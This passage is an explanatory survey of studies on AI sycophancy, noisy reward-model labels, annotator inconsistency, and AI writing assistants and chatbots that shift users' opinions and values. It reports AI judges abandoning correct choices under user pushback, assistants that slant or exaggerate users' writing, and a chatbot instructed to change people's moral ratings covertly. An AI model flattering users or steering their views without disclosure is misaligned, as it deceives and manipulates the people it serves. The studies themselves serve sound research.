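Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the message correctly named the model's choice but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider, the median model switched in 91.4% of trials, not counting two models that Wu excluded because of a coding error. This is a form of *sycophancy*, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy or good advice. Switching can be reasonable on a close call, but the judgments of a model that switches this often mostly reflect the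 other party's opinion.

### What flipped labels do to a reward model

In the third experiment, Wu reversed the labels on a randomly chosen share of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, then trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the data. Wu measured the *reward margin*, the average amount by which a model scores the preferred response above the rejected one, on 8,552 test pairs with their original labels. The margin fell by half when Wu reversed about 16.3% of the training labels for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one.

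Accuracy, the share of test pairs where the preferred response gets the higher score, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%.

A short calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B, and 20% of the labels flip at random. The share of labels favoring A is then

0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74

The Bradley-Terry formula converts a share into a score gap by taking its log-odds, ln(share / (1 − share)). The gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05, less than half its original size. But A still has the higher score, and accuracy only checks which score is higher. For any flip rate f,

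observed share − ½ = (1 − 2f) × (true share − ½)

so random flips pull every preference toward an even split, but can't reverse a majority unless more than half of the labels flip.

| Labels flipped | If 90% prefer A: share of labels (score gap) | If 99% prefer A: share of labels (score gap) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% (2.20) | 99% (4.60) |
| 10% | 82% (1.52) | 89.2% (2.11) |
| 20% | 74% (1.05) | 79.4% (1.35) |
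| 30% | 66% (0.66) | 69.6% (0.83) |
| 50% | 50% (0) | 50% (0) |

Flipped labels shrink the score gaps for strong preferences the most, so a developer can't undo the damage by multiplying every score by the same factor. The gap for a nearly unanimous preference is more than twice the gap for a 90% preference when labels are clean, but the two are almost the same when 20% of labels are flipped. The reward model can then barely distinguish a response that almost everyone rejects from one that 90% of people reject.

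Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes that cancel out. With 10% of labels flipped, Wu's smaller model reversed its pick on 11.3% of test pairs compared with the model trained on clean labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these reversals would probably occur between any two training runs. The correlation between scores and length also rose from 0.16 to 0.29 when 30% of labels were flipped.

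Wu then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and graded the picks with the reward model trained on clean labels. The more labels Wu had flipped, the less this selection helped. At 50% it didn't help at all, which was inevitable because flipping half of all labels at random erases the information in them. More worryingly, every corrupted model gave its own picks higher scores when it had more responses to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would see steady improvement.

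The effect also depended on which labels Wu flipped. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. The smaller model reversed 40% of its picks in the first case and 23% in the second. Wu's explanation is that reward models learn disproportionately from close calls. This is surprising, because the training formula gives some reason to expect the opposite. A flipped label shifts the scores in proportion to the probability the model gives the right answer, which is 0.95 when the model favors that answer by three points but only 0.5 when it favors neither. Someone should repeat the experiment before developers rely on the result.

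Wu flipped close calls because, Wu reasoned, people are most likely to miss a swap when their preference is weak. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from the AI judges, which accepted false claims about their choice more often when that choice had disagreed with the human label. Wu treated such disagreement as a sign of a weak preference.

Random flips are a poor model of framing effects because a leading question can push everyone in the same direction and reverse the majority, as happened in the disease problem. If the developer used the same wording to collect the test labels, accuracy would still look high. Wu agrees that framing causes structured errors and offers the close-call experiment as an illustration, but that experiment selected labels by difficulty, not by wording. It is also unknown how many labels real annotators get wrong. Wu estimates the noise already in HH-RLHF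 at 10% to 15%, because researchers agreed with its annotators only about 63% of the time, and the experiments add flips to that existing noise.

### Answers without opinions

The flip calculation assumes that each person has a true preference that the label may misreport. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported survey results that cast doubt on this assumption. On many policy issues, many people's answers barely correlated with their own answers months later. Converse called these answers *non-attitudes*. People who have no opinion still answer, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

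Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators do the same, and that developers should check whether an answer reflects a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. They distinguish four kinds of answer.

| Kind of answer | Where it comes from | Typical sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no opinion but the task demands an answer | Changes when the same question comes up again | Exclude it or give it less weight |
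| Constructed preference | The person forms it on the spot from whatever stands out | Changes with the wording | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The person misreads the task, or reads a criterion differently from others | Illogical scores on clear cases, or groups that read an item differently | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real attitude, which may be weak | Stable across repeats and wordings | Use it for training |

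Developers can use four consistency tests to help tell them apart: repeating an item later, rewording it, changing the order of presentation, and comparing a person's answers to different items about the same value. Ghafouri and colleagues count two scores on a 100-point scale as consistent if they are within 15 points of each other. These tests miss the differing readings of "helpful" mentioned earlier, so developers also need to interview annotators or compare groups.

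### Different scores for nearly the same thing

Few RLHF datasets contain two judgments of the same response by the same person. The PRISM dataset, mentioned earlier, contains some. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) built it from 1,500 people's conversations with language models and describe it in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect," which recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not display it.

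Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of very similar items that one person had scored at least 15 points apart, and found 136 among 683 pairs (19.9%). This figure overstates instability. The prompt was identical in 135 of the 136 cases, but the reply was identical in only 65. In the rest, people may simply have liked one reply better than the other. When the researchers also required both replies to come from the same model, 44 cases remained, with an average difference of 35 points.

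Some of these ratings are hard to explain as preferences. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They classified all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes, largely because they held that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting.

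They describe the repeated ratings as coming from different occasions, but some may not have. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, people rated two replies from the same model together. A model can easily write the same short reply twice, so some of the 44 cases may be two copies on one screen, and people may feel they are expected to rate them differently. The whole study also took people about 70 minutes on average, while Converse's respondents had months to change their answers. Kirk and colleagues themselves warn that the slider adds noise to each person's ratings, though that noise wouldn't turn a 10 into a 100.

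In the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100. To test the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests and judged three of the pairs equivalent in meaning. For those three, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another request for much the same thing.

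The two reactor requests may not be equivalent. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, so similar requests may differ in harm by design. On average, people rated one reactor request 15 points above the other, which suggests they saw a difference. A pair about finding security flaws in software is better evidence of unstable judgment. The average ratings were nearly equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22.2% of people scored the two more than 30 points apart. These differences canceled out across people, so they look more like unsteady individual judgment than a framing effect that pushes people in one direction.

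### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined what would happen if developers removed inconsistent annotators. PluriHarms has no repeated items, so they used an indirect measure. They grouped the requests into themes such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person

inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within a theme / average variance in random sets of the same size from that person's ratings

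A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across random requests. The half of annotators with lower ratios, who were more consistent, rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. The researchers conclude that unstable annotators are systematically more permissive.

The ratio may instead measure how much an annotator distinguishes between requests on the same topic. Suppose one annotator rates every request about crime at 90, while another rates five such requests at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, depending on what each asks for. If their ratings vary equally across all topics, the first annotator gets a lower ratio and counts as more consistent. But the second may be judging more carefully, and might give exactly the same ratings if asked again. This difference could also produce the 13-point gap, because people who treat whole topics as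 dangerous will tend to have high averages and little variation within topics.

To test how much filtering matters when few people rate each item, Li and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each request scored above 50. They report that filtering changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests, but this figure appears to add the results of two opposite filters. Using only the more consistent half changed 17 of the 150 verdicts, and using only the *less* consistent half changed 11, which together make 28, or 18.7%. A developer who removed the less consistent half would change only 17 verdicts, or 11%. Even 11% is probably high for ordinary data, because the researchers designed the dataset so that 64% of the requests came from the middle of the harm scale, where verdicts change easily.

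Filtering out inconsistent annotators may also remove people with unusual but real views. Li and colleagues treat disagreement about harm as information, and their results give this some support. Given 100 of a person's ratings, the language model GPT-4.1 predicted that person's other 50 with an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when it was given the group's average ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics, politics and psychological traits barely predict who is inconsistent, so a filter may not single out any familiar group. Their data show, though, that it would remove the more lenient annotators, and with them a view about harm.

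Filtering on repeated questions has a different problem, because weak preferences look much like non-attitudes. Someone who picks A 60% of the time will answer a repeated question inconsistently in 48% of cases (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and someone with no preference will do so in 50%. Yet if 100 people with that slight lean answered once each, A would win a majority about 97% of the time. Developers can use the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate preferences from such answers, and would lose a real preference by discarding them. Ghafouri and colleagues allow for weak preferences in their definition of a genuine one, but detecting them would take a great many repeats per person.

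They also argue that a better noise model would not be enough, because an answer with no information in it needs different treatment from one that is informative under one wording. They doubt that carelessness explains the results, because inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. On cost, they answer that repeating 5% of the items would add only about $250 to a $5,000 annotation project. They concede that nobody has yet shown that filtering or reweighting improves a reward model. The repeats would be worth the money even for a developer who never removed any annotators, because without them there is no way to know how much of the disagreement between annotators comes from individuals answering inconsistently.

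## Writing suggestions that move the writer's opinion

An autocomplete tool suggests text while people are still working out what they want to say, and they then present the text they accept as their own. Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral candidate at Cornell University, and colleagues tested whether such a tool can change its users' opinions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026) describes their two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people.

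As participants typed an answer to an essay question, an AI suggested phrases of about 24 words, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. The researchers had set the AI to favor one side. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example in which the question was "Should the death penalty be illegal?" After the participant typed "In my view," the AI suggested text saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

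In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. One group wrote unaided, and another received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favored testing. A third group read a static list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without autocomplete. Everyone then rated their opinion of testing from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"). Questions on unrelated topics disguised the purpose of the study. Those who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote unaided. Reading the static list had a weaker effect.

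The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, so the researchers could see how far each person moved. Each participant wrote about one of four topics. The suggestions now came from GPT-4 and leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and conservative on fracking and voting rights for felons. Participants who received suggestions again moved toward the AI's side, while those who wrote unaided did not. Science News also puts the shift at almost half a point, but does not give separate figures for the two experiments.

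### The first version of the experiment

The method comes from *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,506 people replied to a mock Reddit post asking whether social media is good for society. Participants wrote unaided, with suggestions that praised social media, or with suggestions that criticized it. To generate the suggestions, the researchers gave GPT-3 a hidden instruction followed by the participant's text. When people argued strongly for the other side, the suggestions began to agree with them, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. Ordinary autocomplete has no such instruction, so it may be more likely to reinforce what a writer already thinks than to argue against it.

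Separate judges labeled each sentence as saying that social media is good (1), bad (−1), or both or neither (0). The suggestions moved the average by 0.29 toward the AI's side, or half a standard deviation. In the survey afterwards, opinions shifted by only about 0.2 standard deviations. Of the people who had used the favorable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. The suggestions therefore shifted people's writing more than twice as much as their later stated opinions, which suggests that part of the change was only in the text.

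Convenience probably explains some of that part, since participants were paid and could finish sooner by accepting the suggestions. Those who wrote for less than 160 seconds moved by 0.38 on the sentence scale. But those who took four to six minutes still moved by 0.20, and on average participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text.

Jakesch and colleagues tested one topic. They did not ask for opinions beforehand because they worried that people would feel bound by their first answer. They asked participants at the end what they had thought before the task, but the assistant had already influenced those recollections. Williams-Ceci and colleagues solved this problem by asking for opinions weeks before the task. They also added politically divisive topics, the comparison with a static list, and two attempts to prevent the shift in opinion.

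### Why warnings did not help

About three quarters of the people who received slanted suggestions in the 2026 experiments called them "reasonable and balanced," and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. In the 2023 experiment, only 30% of people who disagreed with the slant noticed it, and only 10% of people whose view the AI supported did.

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and debriefed others immediately afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift. According to Cornell's press release, *AI assistants can sway writers’ attitudes, even when they’re watching for bias* (2026), this surprised the researchers because similar measures had protected people against misinformation in earlier studies.

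Warnings may work less well against slanted suggestions than against misinformation because the suggestions were mostly arguments that a reasonable person could make. A warning about false claims gives people a reason to reject them, but telling people that an argument comes from one side doesn't give them the other side's arguments. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written with a slanted assistant. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because "no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong!" A debriefing has the further disadvantage of coming after people have written the essay.

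Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan that warnings might need to appear alongside the suggestions, but a related test suggests that this may not help. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) showed writers notices such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme." Writers had to acknowledge the notice just before editing an AI-written paragraph, and again before choosing between that paragraph and their own. They edited no more often than writers who saw no notice, and were just as likely to prefer the AI's version.

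Warnings work better in conversation than with writing suggestions. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of misconceptions. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people told nothing about bias, but by only 0.86 or 0.93 among those who had read one of two messages about the AI's political bias. The warnings removed about a quarter of the effect. They may work better in conversation because people can attribute a claim to the AI and discount it, whereas a claim they have put in their own essay no longer has a separate source. Nobody has tested this directly, and the studies also differ in their topics and the wording of their warnings.

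### How writing could change an opinion

One explanation is that people persuade themselves by writing. According to psychologist Daryl Bem's *self-perception theory*, people who have no firm attitude infer one from their own behavior, much as an observer would. Someone who has just written four sentences in favor of standardized testing may conclude that they favor it. *Cognitive dissonance* theory predicts a similar shift, but on the grounds that people dislike a mismatch between what they have said and what they believe, and adjust the belief to reduce it.

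The strongest evidence against self-persuasion seems to be that the shift also occurred among the roughly 30% of participants in the first 2026 experiment who accepted no suggested words. These participants are unlikely to have started out especially sympathetic to the AI's side. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the AI accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none probably started further from its position than average.

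But people can use a suggestion's idea without accepting its words. Bhat and colleagues analyzed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment and sorted the text into 20 topics, such as addiction or connections with friends. When people had seen at least one suggestion about a topic, the odds that their essay covered it were about four times as high. Counting only text that people wrote themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. These figures overstate the effect of the suggestions, because the AI continued what people had already written, so someone writing about addiction would get suggestions about addiction. The difference between the groups is better evidence, because the researchers assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favorable one wrote more about global connections.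 Self-persuasion could therefore work even on people who never accepted a suggestion.

Another explanation is that the suggestions determine which considerations come to mind first, as in query theory. The suggestions appeared whenever people stopped typing, which is when they would normally search their memory for the next point. One interviewee said, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading." People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only 7.5% sooner, because they spent much of their time reading and judging suggestions.

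People who read the same arguments as a static list changed their opinions less than people who received them as writing suggestions. This is some evidence that writers persuade themselves by writing, but the timing also differed. People read the list before they began writing, whereas the suggestions appeared one at a time as they wrote, when each could displace a thought of the writer's own. To isolate the effect of writing, researchers could have a second group watch replays of other people's writing sessions, including the suggestions, without writing anything themselves. If the viewers' opinions moved as far as the writers', self-persuasion would not be needed to explain the result.

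A third possibility is that people take the suggestions as evidence of typical or expert opinion. Jakesch and colleagues found some support for this. Only 15% of the people who disagreed with the AI said it lacked knowledge or expertise. One person Bhat and colleagues interviewed thought the suggestions sounded like they came from someone who had researched the topic, and eventually started accepting them without reading to the end. However, warning people that the assistant was biased did not reduce its effect on their views. This counts against the explanation, because people who know an assistant is biased have less reason to treat its suggestions as typical or expert opinion.

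None of the experiments was designed to distinguish between these explanations, as Williams-Ceci told Dolan. Self-persuasion and the order of thoughts both fit most of the results, and they may well work together, since a person who thinks of the AI's arguments first will also write them down.

### Assistants that nobody has slanted

Williams-Ceci and Jakesch each used a deliberately one-sided AI. Ordinary assistants also change the opinions in a text, though more subtly. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, and told them to preserve the original's voice and meaning. Every model shifted posts in a consistent direction on most topics, for instance in favor of gun control and against atheism. The shifts remained even among posts that stayed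 on their author's side of the issue.

They also modeled what happens when people read each other's edited posts. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), and people repeatedly update theirs by averaging their original opinion with what they read:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average of the edited posts they read

Here λ measures how stubborn people are. In the simplest version, the AI moves each post part of the way toward a fixed point ν:

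edited post = m × opinion + (1 − m) × ν

If everyone starts with the same opinion x and is equally stubborn, the group eventually settles at

x + (1 − m)(ν − x) × (1 − λ) / (1 − m(1 − λ))

The term (1 − m)(ν − x) is the effect of a single edit, and the fraction after it shows how much the network enlarges or shrinks that effect. If everyone starts at 0.50 and the AI moves posts a tenth of the way toward 0.70, the first edit adds 0.02.

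| Stubbornness (λ) | Final opinion | Total shift, compared with one edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 4.7 times as large |
| 0.3 | 0.538 | 1.9 times as large |
| 0.5 | 0.518 | 0.9 times as large |

Small edits therefore add up if people are easily influenced, but not if they give their original opinion half the weight. Tsirtsis and colleagues also found amplification in simulations on real social network data. Their model assumes that readers take edited posts at face value, which may exaggerate the effect. It also assumes that editing a post does not change its author's opinion. If writing with a slanted assistant also changes the author's mind, the total shift would be larger.

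Röttger and colleagues studied writers who could reject the AI's text. In their main experiment, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals, then received a version from Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT to edit until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time. Readers who didn't know which version they were seeing rated the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on scales from 0 to 100. Most writers had said they would not want an AI to make them seem more extreme, yet they preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases.

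When writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own, just over half the time they said it better reflected their opinion. Perhaps the AI put a view they already held into better words. But people who form an opinion while writing may also adopt a stronger version when they read it, especially in fluent prose. The researchers can't distinguish between these possibilities because they measured how readers saw the writers, not whether the writers' own opinions had changed.

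Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. A different method, which generated several paragraphs and picked the one predicted to distort the writer's position least, cut the increase in perceived extremity from 7.4 to 3.4 points. But the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's paragraph fell from 58.9% to 48.8%, probably because the chosen paragraphs also sounded less clear and confident. A company that trains its assistant on users' preferences would therefore have little reason to use this method.

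### How long the shift might last

In the slanted-assistant experiments, the text people wrote changed, and so did the answers they gave in a different format a few minutes later. They were probably not just trying to please the researchers, since only about 14% of participants in the 2023 experiment guessed that it might concern the assistant's effect on opinions. In the second 2026 experiment, the shift also persisted after a debriefing that gave people a reason to correct their answers. People's preferences at that moment probably did change, though no one had to act on them.

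Neither team measured opinions again later. The closest evidence comes from conversations in which an AI was instructed to persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed 2,782 people for a median of ten months, over which the effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. If the effect of writing suggestions faded as much as in the second study, a shift of half a point on the five-point scale would shrink to about 0.07. It might last longer, because people tend to find their own arguments more convincing than other people's, but this is speculation.

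The basic effect also needs independent replication. Jakesch, Bhat, Zalmanson and Naaman worked on both the 2023 and the 2026 experiments, and all the participants were online volunteers writing about an assigned topic. Results from other kinds of suggestion are less consistent. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes a study by Baumler and Daumé in which people's stories still followed stereotypes when the AI suggested single words that went against those stereotypes. This doesn't directly contradict the other experiments, since a single word can't convey an argument, but short suggestions do seem less able to change what a writer says.

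Mor Naaman, the senior researcher on the 2026 experiments, told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania." Writing a single essay with AI suggestions could sway those votes only if the effect lasted until people voted. An assistant that people used every day wouldn't need a lasting effect, because it would shift their opinions again each time they wrote.

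## Conversations with an AI told not to recommend anything

The writing assistants that shifted people's opinions had hidden instructions to favor one side. But people also ask chatbots to help them think through a problem, expecting to make the decision themselves. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether such a conversation changes people's priorities even when the AI is told not to recommend anything.

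The participants, 200 adults in the United States, gave advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit, each of which set a personal interest against an obligation to others. One poster could take a better-paid job in another city or stay in a city that they and their partner both liked. Another, an 18-year-old, wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. The third had signed a lease two hours away, although he paid half the rent at home and did most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability.

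In each of the experiment's three phases, participants read a new dilemma, wrote at least 30 words of advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Only phase 2 involved AI. Before writing their advice in that phase, 150 people discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed text combining answers from the same three models.

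The researchers told each model to be a "thinking partner" for the participant, "never telling them what to recommend and never settling it for them." They also told the models not to advocate for any value, and they named no values in the instructions. Every conversation began with the same question, "what are the main things worth weighing here?" The researchers chose this opening so that the AI wouldn't start by agreeing with whatever the participant already thought. After that, participants typed whatever they liked.

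### Personal and social focus

The questionnaire comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sorts human values into four groups, which form two pairs. *Personal focus* combines openness to change (such as independence and new experiences) with self-enhancement (achievement and power). *Social focus* combines conservation (such as security and tradition) with self-transcendence (concern for other people and for nature). People read statements about an imaginary person and rate how much that person is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). *The Complexities of “Minding the Gap”* gives the example "It is important to him/her to be wealthy" for self-enhancement, and *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* gives "It is important to her to care for nature" for self-transcendence.

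Rahman and colleagues split the questionnaire into three sets of 19 statements, so that nobody saw the same statement twice. They then subtracted social focus from personal focus, weighting each group of values by its number of statements:

score = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

Someone who averages 4.2 for openness, 3.4 for self-enhancement, 3.9 for conservation and 4.6 for self-transcendence scores 3.86 − 4.25 = −0.39, so social values matter somewhat more to them. All the groups started near that level, averaging between −0.29 and −0.47.

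After the conversation, the three AI groups had moved to the personal side of zero. Their scores rose more than those of people who had read the fixed text, by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini, or 0.37 to 0.51 of a standard deviation. For comparison, rating all three self-enhancement statements one point higher would raise the score by 3/7, or 0.43.

Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the readers. Concern for others hardly changed in absolute terms, and fell in relative terms only because people now rated other things higher.

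*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed earlier experiments that tried to change people's values. According to Rahman and colleagues, those experiments generally had small to medium effects, although they directly named or challenged particular values. An AI instructed to do neither produced a shift of similar size.

### What happened by the next task

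In phase 3, which took about six minutes, participants advised on a new dilemma without AI. The differences between the AI groups and the readers had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant.

This doesn't mean people were back where they started. Scores in the AI groups fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points between the last two questionnaires, while the readers' scores rose by 0.11, so roughly a third of the narrowing came from the readers catching up. Across all four groups of values, the AI groups' total change since phase 1 was still more than half as large as it had been right after the conversation. The part of the shift attributable to the conversation was gone, but it is less clear that people's priorities had recovered. The experiment also can't show whether the conversation's effect faded because of time or the new dilemma.

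The conversations influenced people's advice, which shared more words and ideas with their own AI's messages than with the messages another participant had received from the same model about the same dilemma. But Rahman and colleagues detected no tendency for the advice, or for people's rankings of the four groups of values, to become more alike across people.

By the distinctions used so far, this looks like a short-lived change in momentary priorities. The questionnaire asked participants about themselves rather than the dilemma, so they were not just repeating their advice. They also thought the study was about giving advice and assessing AI, which gave them little reason to report particular values. But the evidence is self-reported, and the largest part of it rests on three self-enhancement statements per phase.

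### What the readers were compared on

Both groups met an AI "thinking partner" on the same screen, wrote advice and answered the same kind of questionnaire. Something about the conversation therefore contributed to the shift, which can't come just from thinking about a dilemma, answering questions about values, or seeing text with an AI label.

It is hard to say what caused the shift, because the conversation differed from the reading in several ways. It took people a median of 3.7 minutes longer and required them to write at least five messages. Perhaps anyone who spent that time typing out their thoughts would have shifted. The researchers also limited the fixed text to restating considerations already in the dilemma, whereas a live model could introduce new ones. A better control would have people discuss the dilemma with another person, or write notes to themselves, for the same length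 of time.

The design also provides little evidence about AI compared with no AI, since nobody went through phase 2 without AI. If reading the fixed text also moved people toward personal focus, the total effect is larger than the reported difference.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that the three models pushed people the same way because commercial AI systems tend to express the values of Western, educated and wealthy societies, which give more weight to individual achievement. This is plausible, and the three models' agreement is some evidence for it. But the researchers didn't report whether the AIs devoted more words to the personal side of each dilemma. An AI can carefully avoid recommending anything and still write four sentences about salary and one about the person's partner. Alternatively, the models may have been balanced, and working through a problem with an attentive conversation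 partner may have made people feel more capable and ambitious. Counting the considerations on each side would help to separate these explanations.

### Neutral and persuasive conversations

A neutral instruction on a political topic gave a less certain result. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had 336 Americans discuss defense spending with a chatbot that argued for cuts, argued for an increase or stayed neutral. On an 8-point scale, support for spending fell by 0.44 points after conversations with the chatbot that argued for cuts and rose by 0.18 after those with the one that argued for an increase. It fell by 0.25 after neutral conversations, which was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. That average decrease is hard to reconcile with their breakdown of the neutral group,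 in which 24 people favored more spending after the conversation and 17 favored less. Because every participant talked to a chatbot, the experiment can't show whether the neutral one changed anyone's views.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report a much longer-lasting effect from an AI that did try to sway people. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 ("not immoral at all") to 9 ("extremely immoral"). After each rating, the person talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the person's rating without admitting it. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, it talked about something unrelated, such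 as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating for acts that the chatbot had excused fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and was 6.81 at the follow-up. The chatbot had also argued for judging other acts more strictly with 26 people, whose average rating for those acts rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and was 4.67 at the follow-up. Average ratings did not change significantly after the unrelated conversations.

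People who give an unusually high rating tend to give a lower one next time, because part of the first rating was chance. The reverse is true of unusually low ratings. The chatbot argued for leniency where ratings were high and for strictness where they were low, so ratings would tend to move the way it argued even if it persuaded no one. To check for this, Teng and colleagues looked separately at the acts that people had rated high before an unrelated conversation. Those ratings held steady right after the conversation, which supports the finding that the chatbot had an immediate effect, but they fell significantly over the next two weeks.

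Teng and colleagues answer that the persuaded ratings stayed where they were over the same two weeks. This shows people did not revert, but if the comparison ratings were falling toward the persuaded ones, the gap created by persuasion was shrinking. They did not report the direct test, which would compare the change from the first rating to the follow-up in both sets. The chatbot clearly changed people's judgments at the time, but it is uncertain how much of the two-week effect was persuasion.

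| | Rahman and colleagues | Wise and colleagues | Teng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the AI | Help people reason, recommend nothing | Stay neutral, or argue for one side | Move the rating without saying so |
| Comparison | Fixed AI text about the same dilemma | Neutral against persuasive conversations | Conversation about an unrelated topic |
| Outcome | General value priorities | Preferred level of defense spending | Immorality of a particular act |
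| Last measurement | One task later | Right after the conversation | Two weeks later |

The unrelated conversations in Hong Kong therefore show only that chatting about cats doesn't change what people think of nepotism. To test whether a neutral AI influences people, Teng and colleagues would have needed a chatbot that discussed the manager's decision without trying to change the rating.

The studies measured different outcomes, which may also partly explain why the effects differed in durability. A person who has heard a good excuse for the manager can recall it when the same manager comes up again. Rahman and colleagues followed their conversations with a new dilemma and new statements, so participants had no particular argument to recall. Their experiment found that a shift in broad priorities faded quickly, which doesn't imply that participants' opinions about the dilemma they had discussed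 would have faded as quickly.

### Choices that moved closer together

Rahman and colleagues opened every conversation with a message that didn't reveal the participant's view. In ordinary use, people often say at the start which way they are leaning, and a sycophantic AI may encourage that leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested how this affects people's choices. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30. Some had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on what the person wanted, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger when the gift would be doubled but might get lost. Most of the decisions affected what participants were paid.

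Before deciding, people said which way they were leaning, for example toward sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount." They then decided either without AI, after talking for up to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after talking with a more sycophantic one. The chatbots' instructions differed only in that the researchers told the sycophantic one to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide." Each participant experienced all three conditions.

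The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. If people took this at face value, the two camps should have moved further apart. The researchers measured that by how far the conversation moved each camp's average choice, in standard deviations:

change in gap = effect on people leaning up − effect on people leaning down = −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

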